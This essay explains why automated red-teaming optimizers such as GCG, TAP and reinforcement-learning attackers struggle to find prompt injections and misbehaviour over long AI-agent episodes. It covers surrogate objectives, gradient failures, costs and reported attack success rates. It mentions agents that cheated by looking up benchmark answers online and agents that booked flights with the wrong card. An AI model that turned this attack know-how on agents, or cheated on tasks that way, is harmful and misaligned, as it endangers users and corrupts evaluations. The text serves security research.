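# Why automated optimizers struggle to search long agentic episodes

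## What is being searched, and by what kinds of optimizer?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a command line, and to a program that runs the model's tool calls. Developers test agents by looking for inputs, such as an email, a web page or a request, that lead the agent to leak a file, send money to a stranger or cheat on its task. They do some of this search by hand and much of the rest with optimizers, which are automatic procedures that propose inputs, score them and use the scores to propose better ones. Researchers built most optimizers for chatbots, where one input produces one reply that can be scored at once. An agent may take dozens or hundreds of steps before anyone can tell whether it failed, which makes the search slower, more expensive and harder to steer.

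### The agent loop and the episode

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes first-hand the program inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program sends the model a prompt with the instructions, the tool descriptions and the user's request. The model either requests a tool call or writes a final message to the user. The program executes each requested call, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again, until the model writes the final message. A single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, and each new prompt contains the whole of the previous one, so the prompt grows until the program replaces the older material with a shorter substitute. The final message is often only a small part of what the agent has produced, since the tool calls may also have changed files.

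An episode is one complete run of this kind, from the first instruction to the final state. The horizon, $T$, is the number of steps in the episode. A rollout is one sampled execution of all or part of an episode.

Researchers usually model an episode as a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent sees only part of the world's state and each action moves the world to a new state with some probability. For an email agent, the state includes every message in the mailbox, while the observation at a given step may be five subject lines. In the notation of *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training* (2026), the agent at step $t$ has a history $h_t = (g, o_1, a_1, \dots, o_t)$ containing the goal $g$, its observations and its earlier actions. It samples the next action from a policy, $a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid h_t)$, and the environment returns the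 next observation. The finished sequence, $\tau$, earns a reward, typically one number at the end.

A chatbot's reply is the special case with $T = 1$. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compares this case with an agent episode. With a single reply, the process starts from one prompt, moves deterministically to its end and receives one score, whereas an agent episode has $T > 1$, uncertain transitions and a reward that may depend on everything that happened.

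### The objective

Let $x$ stand for whatever the tester controls, and let $R(\tau)$ be 1 if the target agent (the model under test, with its tools and the program that runs them) fails in the episode and 0 if it doesn't. Two rollouts with the same $x$ can end differently, so the thing to maximize is an average:

$$J(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p(\cdot \mid x)}\left[R(\tau)\right], \qquad p(\tau \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} q_x(o_t \mid h_{t-1}, a_{t-1})\,\pi(a_t \mid h_t)$$

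$q_x$ is the probability that the environment, with $x$ planted in it, returns observation $o_t$ given everything earlier in the episode (at $t=1$, only the goal). Once the agent has read $x$, the text stays in later histories $h_t$ unless it is dropped from them. Because $R$ is 0 or 1, $J(x)$ is the probability that $x$ works, which a tester estimates as the fraction of runs in which it does.

The chatbot version of the problem has much the same form. *Red-Bandit* (Ziakas, Loo and colleagues, 2025) defines it as finding the prompt $p$ that maximizes $r(\mathcal{T}(p))$, a harmfulness score for the target model's reply. The agent version has more steps between the input and the score, and an agent can agree to a harmful request but fail to carry it out. *T-MAP* (2026), an evolutionary search over prompts for tool-using agents, grades each episode as refused, ended in a tool error, partly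 carried out or fully carried out. With a plain evolutionary baseline, the target (an agent built on GPT-5-mini) refused 23.1% of the final prompts and fully carried out 32.5%. For the remaining 44% or so, it called tools but hit an error or only partly carried out the request. A search that scored only whether the agent's text sounded willing would have counted many of those episodes as successes.

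A language model made those judgments. AgentDojo, a set of simulated email, banking, travel and Slack environments, has stricter scoring, in which fixed functions inspect the final state and check, for example, whether a particular email was sent. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) measures success that way, but the quantity it defines for the optimizer is the probability that the model produces a chosen target output, given a context containing the attacker's text. This is a surrogate objective, an easier quantity optimized in place of $J$.

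### Why search at all?

An alternative is to run the agent on ordinary tasks, with nothing planted to provoke bad behavior, and read the logs. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) did this in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, with 21,730 rollouts of nine models on nine benchmarks. Using a language model to help read logs from four of the benchmarks, they found agents that had booked flights with the wrong credit card and agents that had looked up a benchmark's answers online instead of solving the task.

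Sampling of this sort estimates $\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[J(x)]$, the failure rate averaged over some distribution $D$ of ordinary situations. Search looks for $\max_x J(x)$, which can be much higher. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested two defenses against prompt injection, which is text planted in material an agent reads to redirect it. One defense marks the trusted text with delimiters, and the other repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. AgentDojo's fixed collection of attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while a search adapted to the defenses succeeded more than 95% of the time against both.

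For prompt injection, the maximum over $x$ is what matters, because a real attacker chooses $x$ and will choose a good one. Nasr and colleagues therefore did not tightly limit the attacker's computation. Their result shows that the defenses can be broken, but it doesn't measure how often an ordinary user would encounter a text that effective.

The case for searching is less clear for misconduct that nobody planted, like the credit-card bookings. No adversary is picking the situation, so a contrived $x$ with a high $J(x)$ may never come up. The argument for searching anyway is that agents run very often. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 ordinary episodes would occur about ten times in a million, but a sample of 21,730 has only about a one-in-five chance of containing it. The search has to stay within plausible situations, though, or its findings won't be relevant.

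The scoring differs too. A tester who plants an instruction knows in advance which action counts as success and can write a check for it. To score unplanted misconduct, the tester has to recognize bad behavior that nobody specified in advance and confirm that $x$ doesn't amount to a request for it. So I would not treat a low prompt-injection rate as evidence about unprompted cheating, or the reverse.

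### What the tester can vary

The narrowest choice of $x$ is one text at a fixed insertion point. AgentDojo has placeholders for such text where outside material would naturally appear, such as the body of an email. Hofer and colleagues optimized such texts either for a single known task or for a whole set of tasks at once, so that the same text should work whatever the user asks. Gradients cannot pass from the final state back to the text through the tools and the program around the model, and random variation between rollouts makes it harder to compare two candidates. Success may also be so rare that the optimizer has no improvements in score to follow. Credit assignment (working out which earlier decision caused a later reward) is comparatively easy because the attacker made only one decision, though it still helps to know at which step the agent stopped following the text.

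An adaptive attacker acts at many turns and chooses each move based on what the target has done so far. *There are Levels to It* (2025) treats red-teaming in dialogue as a decision process in which the state is the conversation so far and the action is the attacker's next utterance. Here $x$ is a policy, a rule for choosing what to write next given what the attacker has seen, rather than a string. The optimizer still faces all the difficulties of searching for a single text, and credit assignment now applies in full. If an attack succeeds after twelve messages, the optimizer has to work out which of them caused the success. The attacker model must also fit a growing record of the episode into its limited context.

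The tester can also vary the whole scenario, including the user's task, the files, the available tools, and the messages from other people. Searches for unplanted misconduct tend to need this freedom because there is no hostile instruction to reword. Many of these choices, such as whether a tool exists, have no gradient even in principle. Rare success is most damaging in this kind of search because the space is so large. An attacker model that writes a scenario also has to keep dozens of documents consistent within its context. When a scenario does produce a failure, the optimizer has to work out which element of the setup mattered. *T-MAP* broadens the search slightly. It spreads its search over 64 combinations of risk category and attack style, so it varies the kind of harm as well as the wording, but it keeps the tools fixed.

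### Three families of optimizer

Nasr and colleagues describe most automated attacks as a single loop that proposes candidates, scores them, selects some and updates the procedure that proposes the next batch. Families of attacks differ mainly in where the candidates come from.

Gradient-guided token search searches over the tokens, or word fragments, that a model reads. The standard method is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which uses gradients to shortlist token replacements and keeps the best one tested. It needs access to the model's weights. Nasr and colleagues report that its original budget was 500 steps of 512 queries each to optimize a 20-token suffix. They consider current gradient attacks on language models unreliable and generally recommend methods that work directly on text.

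In tree search, a language model proposes the candidates. In Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), an attacker model writes several variants of a candidate, the target responds, and an evaluator model scores the responses. The search keeps the best candidates and branches again from each. The attacker sees the earlier scores and responses, so it can base its revisions on them instead of swapping tokens. Hofer and colleagues started from three roots, with three variants per candidate, at most eight survivors per round and a depth of five, or roughly a hundred candidates in a full search. The method requires only the ability to query the target, not gradients. *T-MAP* is a related method that mutates earlier prompts and keeps statistics on which tool-to-tool transitions succeeded.

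Reinforcement learning changes the attacker model itself. The attacker samples inputs, each earns a reward, and a policy-gradient update makes each input more likely in proportion to its reward. Training takes a lot of compute, but the tester can reuse the trained attacker on new cases. A known weakness, described in *Active Attacks* (2025), is that an attacker that only maximizes reward settles on a few high-scoring inputs and leaves other failures unexplored. To address this, Ziakas and colleagues trained ten specialist attackers, one per style, and chose among them during the test. Against GPT-4o, one version succeeded on 29.8% of harmful instructions with a single attempt and on 93.3% with at least one of ten attempts (attack success rate "@10"). These figures come from a chatbot test that counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, a far easier standard than a completed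 bank transfer. OpenAI also used reinforcement learning to train large attackers, first for its Atlas browser agent in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) and later as *GPT‑Red* (2026).

### What one search would cost

In an invented example, one episode of an office agent takes 60 tool calls, 200,000 tokens and 20 minutes, and costs 2 dollars. The attacker's first attempts succeed 0.1% of the time. The price is plausible, since Kapoor and colleagues spent about 40,000 dollars and 2.5 billion tokens on 21,730 rollouts, or roughly 1.84 dollars and 115,000 tokens each.

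Now give this agent GCG's original budget, and test every candidate on a full episode:

$$500 \times 512 = 256{,}000 \text{ episodes}$$

$$256{,}000 \times \$2 = \$512{,}000, \qquad 256{,}000 \times 20 \text{ minutes} \approx 85{,}000 \text{ machine-hours}$$

Parallel machines shorten the search only up to a point, because each round depends on the scores from the round before. Even with 512 copies of the agent running at once, 500 rounds of 20 minutes take almost seven days. That covers only one rollout per candidate, for one text and one task.

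Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* that agentic coding tasks consumed about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-turn chat about code. If price followed token count, the same number of tests on a chatbot would cost around 430 dollars instead of 512,000. They also found that the costliest of four runs on the same problem typically used about twice the tokens of the cheapest, so a fixed 2 dollars per episode is a simplification.

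In practice, testers run few or no full episodes during the search. The GCG runs of Hofer and colleagues went through 800 steps of 256 candidates, about 205,000 in all, in around an hour and a half on one graphics processor. This is fast because GCG scores a candidate by the probability of a fixed sentence and never runs the episode. Their TAP evaluator scored the agent's first response, and they ran complete episodes only after the search, six for each finished text. *T-MAP* runs every candidate and reads the resulting trajectory, but it tries only 300 prompts per environment. For the invented office agent, that would cost 600 dollars, and at a success rate of 0.1%, those 300 episodes would produce 0.3 successes on average.

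## Why can gradients not guide the search through a whole episode?

A gradient is a list of derivatives, one for each number that enters a calculation, and it shows which small changes would raise or lower the result. Gradients are useful in a search because they replace much of the trial and error. For example, a text of 20 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000 has two million possible one-token replacements, and a tester who has a model's weights can estimate the effect of all of them on a single reply with one forward pass and one backward pass. The tester cannot do the same calculation from a planted text to the end of an agent episode. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 also suggest that gradients can add surprisingly little even where they exist.

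### Where the chain rule breaks

Suppose a tester plants $x$ in an email. The agent reads it and picks an action $a_t$, the program carries out the action, and the outside world moves to a new state $s_t$, such as a mailbox with one more sent message. The next observation, $o_{t+1}$, describes part of that state, and the agent reads it before picking its next action. If every link were a smooth function, the chain rule would multiply the derivatives along the way:

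$$\frac{\partial R}{\partial x} = \frac{\partial R}{\partial s_T}\,\frac{\partial s_T}{\partial a_T}\,\frac{\partial a_T}{\partial o_T}\cdots\frac{\partial o_{t+1}}{\partial s_t}\,\frac{\partial s_t}{\partial a_t}\,\frac{\partial a_t}{\partial x}$$

Each action also depends on all the earlier observations, so the full expression is a sum of many such products, but they all fail in the same places.

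Gradients stop being useful when the program draws a token. Before the draw, the model computes a probability for each possible next token, and those probabilities vary smoothly with the numbers that represent the input. But for a given random draw, a slight change to the input usually leaves the chosen token the same, so the derivative is zero. At the thresholds where the choice switches to a different token, the derivative does not exist.

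The tool call also breaks the chain of derivatives. The program parses the agent's text and runs code, often on another company's server where the tester cannot inspect it. An account number with one wrong digit belongs to someone else or to nobody, so a payment cannot move slightly closer to the attacker's account. The result comes back as text, which is also discrete. The final check returns 0 or 1, so its output is constant except where it jumps between the two.

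A product is zero if any of its factors is zero, so the derivative of a single finished episode with respect to $x$ is zero almost everywhere, however close the text was to success. This is true even with access to the model's weights.

### The gradient on a recorded transcript

A tester can still compute a gradient for a single step of a recorded run. The tester fixes everything the agent read and did up to step $t$, except for a slot that holds $x$. The probability that the model's next output is some chosen text $y^*$ is a smooth function of the vectors that represent $x$ inside the model, so backpropagation computes its gradient exactly. This probability is the surrogate objective from the previous section.

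For one step, that gradient also describes the live agent. If $y^*$ is the first thing the agent writes after reading $x$, none of its earlier actions depended on $x$, so rewording $x$ leaves the recorded history as plausible as before. At later steps this no longer holds. Let $h$ be everything in the history apart from $x$, and let $p_x(h)$ be the probability that a live episode with $x$ in it produces that history. The probability of $y^*$ at step $t$ is

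$$P_t(x) = \sum_h p_x(h)\,\pi(y^* \mid h, x)$$

and its derivative has two parts:

$$\nabla P_t(x) = \sum_h p_x(h)\,\nabla \pi(y^* \mid h, x) \;+\; \sum_h \pi(y^* \mid h, x)\,\nabla p_x(h)$$

Backpropagation on a recorded transcript gives $\nabla \pi(y^* \mid h, x)$ for one $h$, which is a single sample from the first sum. It omits the second sum, which measures how changing $x$ alters which histories occur, because the transcript is fixed.

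A wording's effect on earlier actions, which the gradient misses, can outweigh the effect it measures. In a hypothetical episode, the agent reads the planted text at step 3, opens an invoice at step 5 and might make a payment at step 9. On the recorded transcript, where the invoice is already open, a new wording raises the probability of the payment from 1% to 40%. In live episodes, the same wording also cuts the probability that the agent opens the invoice from 50% to 1%. The chance that the agent opens the invoice and then makes the payment therefore falls from 0.5% to 0.4%, although the optimizer recorded a fortyfold improvement.

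The tester can record a new transcript after every few changes, but each recording requires running another episode, and the gradient on the new transcript still omits the second sum.

### How GCG uses the gradient

GCG works on a frozen context of this kind. Zou, Wang and colleagues introduced it for chatbots in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). The tester picks a target sentence $y^*$ of $m$ tokens, typically one in which the model agrees to the request, and GCG searches for an $x$ that minimizes

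$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\sum_{j=1}^{m} \log \pi(y^*_j \mid c, x, y^*_{<j})$$

where $c$ is the rest of the context and $y^*_{<j}$ is the part of the target sentence before token $j$. A low loss means that the model is likely to write the sentence.

Each token has an embedding, a vector that stands for it inside the model. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TAO-Attack*, write out how GCG gets from the gradient to a ranking of tokens. Let $e_i$ be the embedding now at position $i$ and $e_v$ the embedding of a possible replacement $v$. A first-order approximation gives

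$$\mathcal{L}(e_v) \approx \mathcal{L}(e_i) + \nabla_{e_i}\mathcal{L}^{\top}(e_v - e_i)$$

The terms containing only $e_i$ are the same for every replacement, so GCG can rank the whole vocabulary by $\nabla_{e_i}\mathcal{L}^{\top} e_v$. One backward pass gives the gradient for all positions.

This approximation is reliable only for small moves, and replacing a token is never a small move, because nothing lies between one token and the next. GCG therefore uses the gradient only to draw up a shortlist, which it then tests. In the configuration that Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025), in *May I have your Attention?*, used, each round goes as follows:

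1. Compute the gradient, and for each of the 20 positions list the 256 most promising replacements, which makes 5,120 candidates.
2. Draw 512 of these at random and compute the exact loss of each with a forward pass.
3. Move to the candidate with the lowest loss and start the next round from there.

After 500 rounds, GCG returns the best text it has found. Testing candidates takes nearly all of the time. Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling*, measured about nine seconds per round on a chat model with seven billion parameters, or roughly 77 minutes for 500 rounds. They then used GPT-2, a much smaller model, to discard unpromising candidates before the larger model tested the rest. The search ran 3.5 times as fast, and its success rate rose from 69% to 81%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the added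 randomness helped.

A low loss does not guarantee a successful attack because, as Xu and colleagues point out, a chatbot can write the target sentence and then refuse or continue with something harmless. They added penalties for both outcomes and changed the ranking rule, which in ordinary GCG can favor a large step in a poor direction. Their version succeeded on every request in their test against three chat models of about seven billion parameters. On Llama 2, the most resistant of the three, ordinary GCG succeeded on 54% of requests and TAP on 4%. So gradient-guided search can work well against small chatbots, at least when judged by a chatbot test.

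With an agent, the surrogate is further from the goal, because the agent has to make a correct tool call and not merely agree to make one. Hofer and colleagues tried a closer surrogate, using the tool call itself as $y^*$, but it was harder to optimize. On a reduced set of tasks, GCG's success rate was about 5%, compared with about 13% when the target was a sentence announcing the action. They attribute the difference to the format, because a tool call is long and a single misplaced character makes it invalid.

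### GCG and TAP against the same agents

Hofer and colleagues compared GCG with TAP in AgentDojo. They combined five user tasks with four attacker goals in each of its four environments, making 80 task pairs. GCG optimized 15 tokens before a plain statement of the attacker's goal and 15 after it. For TAP, GPT-5 wrote the candidates and GPT-5-mini scored them. The researchers repeated each search four times with different random seeds.

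The table gives attack success rates for texts tailored to one known task and for universal texts, which had to work across many tasks. GCG could not run on GPT-5, whose weights are not public, so the GCG figures for GPT-5 come from texts optimized on open models.

| Search | Qwen3-4B, known task | Qwen3-4B, universal | GPT-5, known task | GPT-5, universal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 23.0% | 24.1% | under 1% | under 1% |
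| TAP with GPT-5 as attacker | 44.6% | 45.2% | 4.5% | 4.7% |
| TAP with GPT-5-mini as attacker | 36.6% | 10.7% | 2.8% | 0.4% |

With GPT-5 as the attacker, TAP succeeded almost twice as often as GCG on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, without using its weights. A universal TAP run took 2.4 hours, while a universal GCG run took 21.9 hours because every candidate had to go through all 18 training tasks. These are wall-clock times, so they don't measure the computation GPT-5 needed on OpenAI's servers.

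In the last row, where GPT-5-mini was the attacker, universal TAP fell to 10.7%, less than half of GCG's rate. The comparison therefore shows that a search led by a frontier model beat GCG on a target with four billion parameters, but not that tree search beats gradient search in general. For universal texts, TAP's lead depended on which model wrote them. In the office environment, which has email, a calendar and files, universal GCG did at least as well as TAP.

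In another experiment, Hofer and colleagues isolated the gradient's effect by replacing GCG's gradient-based shortlist with random tokens and keeping everything else the same. On Qwen3-4B, in two of the four environments, the random version succeeded about 33% of the time and the gradient version about 25%. At least one of four searches succeeded on about 67% of task pairs with the random version and 50% with the gradient version. Because these results cover only one small model and two environments, I would read them as a tie and not as evidence that random proposals are better.

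The random version still computed the exact loss of every candidate and kept the one with the lowest loss, so it relied on the model's probabilities as much as ordinary GCG does. Surrounding the attacker's goal with random tokens, without any search, worked clearly worse. The loss therefore helped choose among candidates, but its gradient did little to find better ones.

Using gradients from another model doesn't solve the problem of missing weights. Hofer and colleagues took texts that had worked on Qwen3-4B and tried them on seven other models. In this subset, the universal texts succeeded 47.5% of the time on the original model and 36.0% of the time on a larger model from the same family. They succeeded less than 2% of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 7.7% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Outside testers face this problem, but developers testing their own agents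 don't because they have the weights.

The study does not vary episode length, so it can't show how any of these rates change as $T$ grows. GCG's loss covered one output on a fixed context, where the gradient is most trustworthy. The study shows that gradients already worked poorly there, even without the difficulties a long episode could add.

### Why the shortlist helps so little

Pandya and colleagues had reached a similar result in a simpler setting. They studied StruQ and SecAlign, two defenses that fine-tune a model to ignore instructions inside text marked as data. The attack planted an instruction to print one fixed word and succeeded if the reply began with that word. There were no tools and only one reply, so nothing broke the path from the text to the model's probabilities.

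They ran GCG on 50 examples, once with its usual gradient-based shortlist and once with random replacements. Both versions started from the same text and ran for 500 rounds, with 512 tests per round. They compared the lowest loss each version reached. In single runs, one version often beat the other by a wide margin, but neither won consistently. As they averaged over more starting texts, the standard deviation of the difference shrank from 8.4 to 2.5, and its mean stayed close to zero. With only one run, they could easily have mistaken a lucky start for a benefit of the gradient.

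Their explanation is that the loss is too uneven for gradients to guide the search. A gradient describes the slope at the current text, but the nearest alternative is a whole token away, where the slope may be completely different. If so, the problem comes from combining discrete text with this particular loss, and it would arise with or without tool calls.

A different loss might behave better, and Pandya and colleagues built one around attention. A language model contains many attention heads, often more than a thousand, and each one spreads a total weight of 1 over the earlier tokens when the model computes the next token. If $A_k[j]$ is the weight that head $k$ gives to token $j$, and $P$ is the set of positions holding the attacker's instruction, the new loss is

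$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{att}}(x) = \sum_k w_k \left(1 - \sum_{j \in P} A_k[j]\right)$$

The attention loss reaches zero when every head the method includes puts all of its attention on the attacker's instruction. The weight $w_k$ reflects how strongly the probability of the target word responds to small changes in head $k$, and the method ignores the least responsive 75% of heads. The attack, called ASTRA, first minimizes the attention loss and then uses the result as the starting text for ordinary GCG.

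Against SecAlign, with 20 adjustable tokens, ASTRA raised the success rate from 32.5% to 75% on a Mistral model and from 12.5% to 20% on a Llama 3 model. With 25 tokens, GCG succeeded 32.5% of the time on Llama 3 and ASTRA 57.5%. These rates come from 40 examples, so each example counts for 2.5 percentage points. Increasing the number of tokens from 20 to 35 also raised the success rate of GCG alone on Llama 3 from 12.5% to 45%.

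ASTRA and GCG build and test their shortlists in the same way, so the gain came from the new loss and the better starting text it produced. This is encouraging for white-box testing, because it means gradients can still be useful even though GCG's ordinary loss fails. However, the new loss does not extend the gradient to later steps, because attention on a frozen transcript still concerns only the next output. Pandya and colleagues also left for future work any attack whose target text depends on the conversation, such as leaking private data the agent has just read.

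### Memory on a long transcript

To compute a gradient, a computer has to keep intermediate results from the forward pass until the backward pass needs them. Yang, Alrabah and colleagues (2026), in *GBC*, give the memory this takes as proportional to $n \cdot d \cdot L$, where $n$ is the number of tokens, $d$ the size of the model's internal vectors and $L$ the number of layers. For a transcript of 100,000 tokens and a small model with $d = 4{,}096$ and $L = 32$, storing a single vector per token per layer at two bytes per number takes

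$$100{,}000 \times 4{,}096 \times 32 \times 2 \approx 26 \text{ gigabytes}$$

In practice, each layer produces several such vectors.

Yang and colleagues save memory by running a fixed prefix of $k$ tokens without gradients, which replaces $n$ with $n - k$. A tester could do the same with everything before the planted text. If that text sits at token 90,000, the 26 gigabytes shrink to under 3. If it sits at token 10,000 and the behavior of interest comes near the end, the total is still about 24. So the saving is smallest when a text has to influence an action many steps later.

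ASTRA's memory use grows faster, because each attention head has a weight for every pair of tokens. At 100,000 tokens and two bytes per weight, one head in one layer would need 20 gigabytes. Ordinary software avoids storing the full table of weights, but ASTRA has to read it. Even on short inputs, Pandya and colleagues found ASTRA about half as fast as GCG, and they had to drop 10 of their 50 examples because the hardware couldn't handle them. More hardware, or recomputing values instead of storing them, can solve the memory problem, but the derivative of a tool call would still be missing.

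### Continuous relaxations and learned simulators

One way to get gradients through the discrete parts is to make those parts continuous. A relaxation replaces a single token with a weighted blend, say 60% of one token's embedding and 40% of another's. The Gumbel-Softmax method does this with random weights that gradually concentrate on one token. Gradients can pass through the blend, and the optimizer rounds it to real tokens at the end. Zhao and colleagues say earlier attacks of this kind had limited success. They suspect that large models magnify the difference between the blend and the rounded text.

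Even a perfect relaxation of $x$ would carry gradients only as far as the first tool call. The agent's output would have to be a blend too, and an email server can't accept an address that is 60% one person's and 40% another's. Once the program rounds the output to real text, gradients are blocked again.

A learned simulator is meant to fix that second break. The tester would train a neural network to predict the tool results and run the agent against the network instead of the real tools. If everything passed between the agent and the network stayed in blended form, gradients could flow from the last step back to the first. But errors accumulate. If the simulator got each result right 98% of the time, independently, it would get all the results right in only about 30% of 60-step episodes. The search would make this worse, because an optimizer that maximizes predicted failures tends to find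 texts for which the prediction is wrong. A simulator seems more useful for screening candidates so that fewer need real episodes, and screening needs no gradients.

### Written critiques in place of derivatives

Some methods use a "textual gradient", in which a language model reads an output and its evaluation, writes a critique, and works out how the prompt behind the output should change. Another call to the model then rewrites the prompt. In this analogy, the critique is the derivative, and passing critiques from one component to the next is the chain rule. Text can pass through a tool call, so a real gradient of this kind would solve the problem. But Zhou, Uehara and colleagues (2025), who use textual gradients to generate training data in *ToolGrad*, state explicitly that these are not mathematical gradients.

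Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, tested whether textual critiques behave like gradients. They optimized prompts for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on science questions, logic puzzles and arithmetic. If critiques acted as gradients, training on wrong answers should lower accuracy, but the researchers found no significant loss when they supplied deliberately wrong answers. Repeated training on 30 questions should also lead to overfitting, in which a system gets better on its training examples and worse on new ones. But after 100 steps, accuracy on the training questions was about the same as after the first ten.

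A critique can improve a prompt for the wrong reason. One of the best prompts for the logic puzzles was written after the critic wrongly claimed that one puzzle had a definite solution. The new prompt told the model that such puzzles always have one, and accuracy rose because "unknown" was rarely the right answer in that collection.

The critiques were still of some use. On two of the three question sets, prompts written with feedback did better than prompts the model had improved without seeing any results. In a follow-up on the logic puzzles, writing five new prompts per step and keeping the best one also helped, while writing only one and checking it did not. Critiques seem to act as hints to a model that can already write good prompts, and much of the progress comes from trying several rewrites and keeping the best. The evidence covers only one model and no tool-use tasks, and the tests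 that included selection had too few runs to detect anything but very large effects.

Yang and colleagues combine real and textual gradients in a multi-agent system. They use true derivatives to measure how strongly one agent's recorded output influenced the next agent's, then have a language model rewrite the prompts of the agents that contributed most to an error. On a benmark of booking conversations, this raised the share of turns in which a system built on Qwen-3-32B correctly tracked the user's requirements from 28.9% to 54.4%. With Llama 3.3 70B, the same variant cut the share of conversations that ended successfully from 57% to 7%. Derivatives can help locate an error in a recording, but they can't ensure that the rewritten prompt is better.

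TAP also uses written feedback, since the attacker model revises its texts based on earlier scores and replies. In tests by Hofer and colleagues, the attacker's refusals caused some of the failures. With GPT-5-mini as the attacker, 37% of the searches that found nothing ended with an empty text because the model had declined to write one. In some other texts, the attacker openly warned the target agent that the text was an attack. After the researchers changed the attacker's instructions and the scoring, empty texts fell to 2%, but texts containing a politely worded refusal rose from 10% to 21%.

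The judge's scores were also unreliable. The judge was told to reward signs of intent and partial progress in the agent's first response. This gave the search more information than a check of the final state, which usually returns 0. Hofer and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts with AgentDojo's own checks and found that it missed no successful attacks, but many of the successes it reported were false. Its precision was 52.3% on Qwen3-4B, meaning that just over half of the attacks it passed had worked, and 29.4% on GPT-5.

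Together with the judge's overall accuracy of 53.1% on Qwen3-4B, these figures imply that it passed about 98% of the attempts it was compared on. Selection may explain some of this, since the search keeps high-scoring texts. Still, a judge that passes nearly everything gives the search little basis for ranking candidates. It also ends the search too early, because TAP stopped as soon as the average score passed a threshold. Judging the first response, like using the recorded transcript, covers only the step right after the planted text and misses everything that can go wrong later.

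### Updating the attacker without differentiating the environment

Reinforcement learning gets a true gradient by differentiating something else. It leaves the text, the tools and the target agent alone and differentiates the attacker model's probability of writing each text. Call that probability $\mu_\phi(x)$, where $\phi$ stands for the attacker's weights. The quantity to maximize is the attacker's average success rate:

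$$F(\phi) = \sum_x \mu_\phi(x)\,J(x)$$

Only $\mu_\phi$ depends on $\phi$. However complicated the episode is, $J(x)$ is a fixed number for each text, so the derivative passes it by:

$$\nabla_\phi F = \sum_x J(x)\,\nabla_\phi \mu_\phi(x)$$

To estimate this sum by sampling, it has to become an average over texts that the attacker really writes. Since the derivative of $\log \mu$ is $\nabla\mu / \mu$, one can replace $\nabla_\phi \mu_\phi(x)$ with $\mu_\phi(x)\,\nabla_\phi \log \mu_\phi(x)$:

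$$\nabla_\phi F = \sum_x \mu_\phi(x)\,J(x)\,\nabla_\phi \log \mu_\phi(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mu_\phi,\ \tau \sim p(\cdot \mid x)}\left[R(\tau)\,\nabla_\phi \log \mu_\phi(x)\right]$$

The last step uses the fact that $J(x)$ is the average of $R(\tau)$ over episodes with $x$ planted in them. This is the score-function identity, and the policy-gradient update follows from it. The attacker writes a text, and the tester runs the episode and records whether the attack worked. Backpropagation runs only through the attacker model, so the target agent can be a hosted model and the tools can be real programs.

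A case with two texts shows the identity at work. The attacker writes text A with probability $p$ and text B with probability $1 - p$, where $p = 1/(1+e^{-\phi})$. A works in 10% of episodes and B in 2%. Differentiating $F = 0.10\,p + 0.02\,(1-p)$ directly gives $0.08\,p(1-p)$, which is 0.02 when $p = 0.5$. For the sampled version, $\nabla_\phi \log \mu_\phi$ is $+0.5$ when the attacker writes A and $-0.5$ when it writes B, so the average is

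$$0.5 \times 0.10 \times 0.5 \;-\; 0.5 \times 0.02 \times 0.5 = 0.02$$

The two agree, and the positive sign means the update makes A more likely. The calculation does not require knowing why A works better.

The identity also covers an attacker that sends several messages in the course of an episode. The probability of the whole episode is then a product of the attacker's choices, the target's choices and the environment's responses. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the terms for the target and the environment drop out because they don't contain $\phi$. If $u_k$ is the attacker's $k$-th message and $z_k$ is what it had seen before writing it, what remains is

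$$\nabla_\phi F = \mathbb{E}\left[R(\tau) \sum_{k} \nabla_\phi \log \mu_\phi(u_k \mid z_k)\right]$$

The same reward multiplies every message, helpful or not, which makes the estimate noisier as the messages add up.

The identity can also recover the part of the derivative that a frozen transcript leaves out. A tester with the target's weights could apply it to the target's own actions and estimate how $x$ changes which histories occur. The average success rate over whole episodes therefore has a gradient, but estimating it takes complete live episodes, and in this basic form only the successful ones contribute. In the two-text example, 94% of the episodes fail and add zero to the estimate. For the office agent of the previous section, whose first attackers succeed 0.1% of the time, 999 out of 1,000 episodes would add zero.

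## How does randomness hide which candidate is better?

Without a usable gradient, an optimizer has to run candidates and compare their scores, which in a live episode depend partly on chance. The same planted text may lead an agent to send out a file in one run and do nothing in the next. A tester who runs two candidates once each and keeps the one that worked has little evidence that it works more often.

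### Where the variation comes from

The most familiar source of randomness is the draw of each token. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0 the program always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should produce the same text every time.

Even at temperature 0, a model often gives different answers to the same prompt. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 1,000 answers to one prompt at temperature 0 included 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 continued one way and eight another. They differed because the server's workload varied. A server processes several customers' requests together, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chips add numbers. Computers round as they go, so a different order can give a slightly different total, which is enough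 to change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks.

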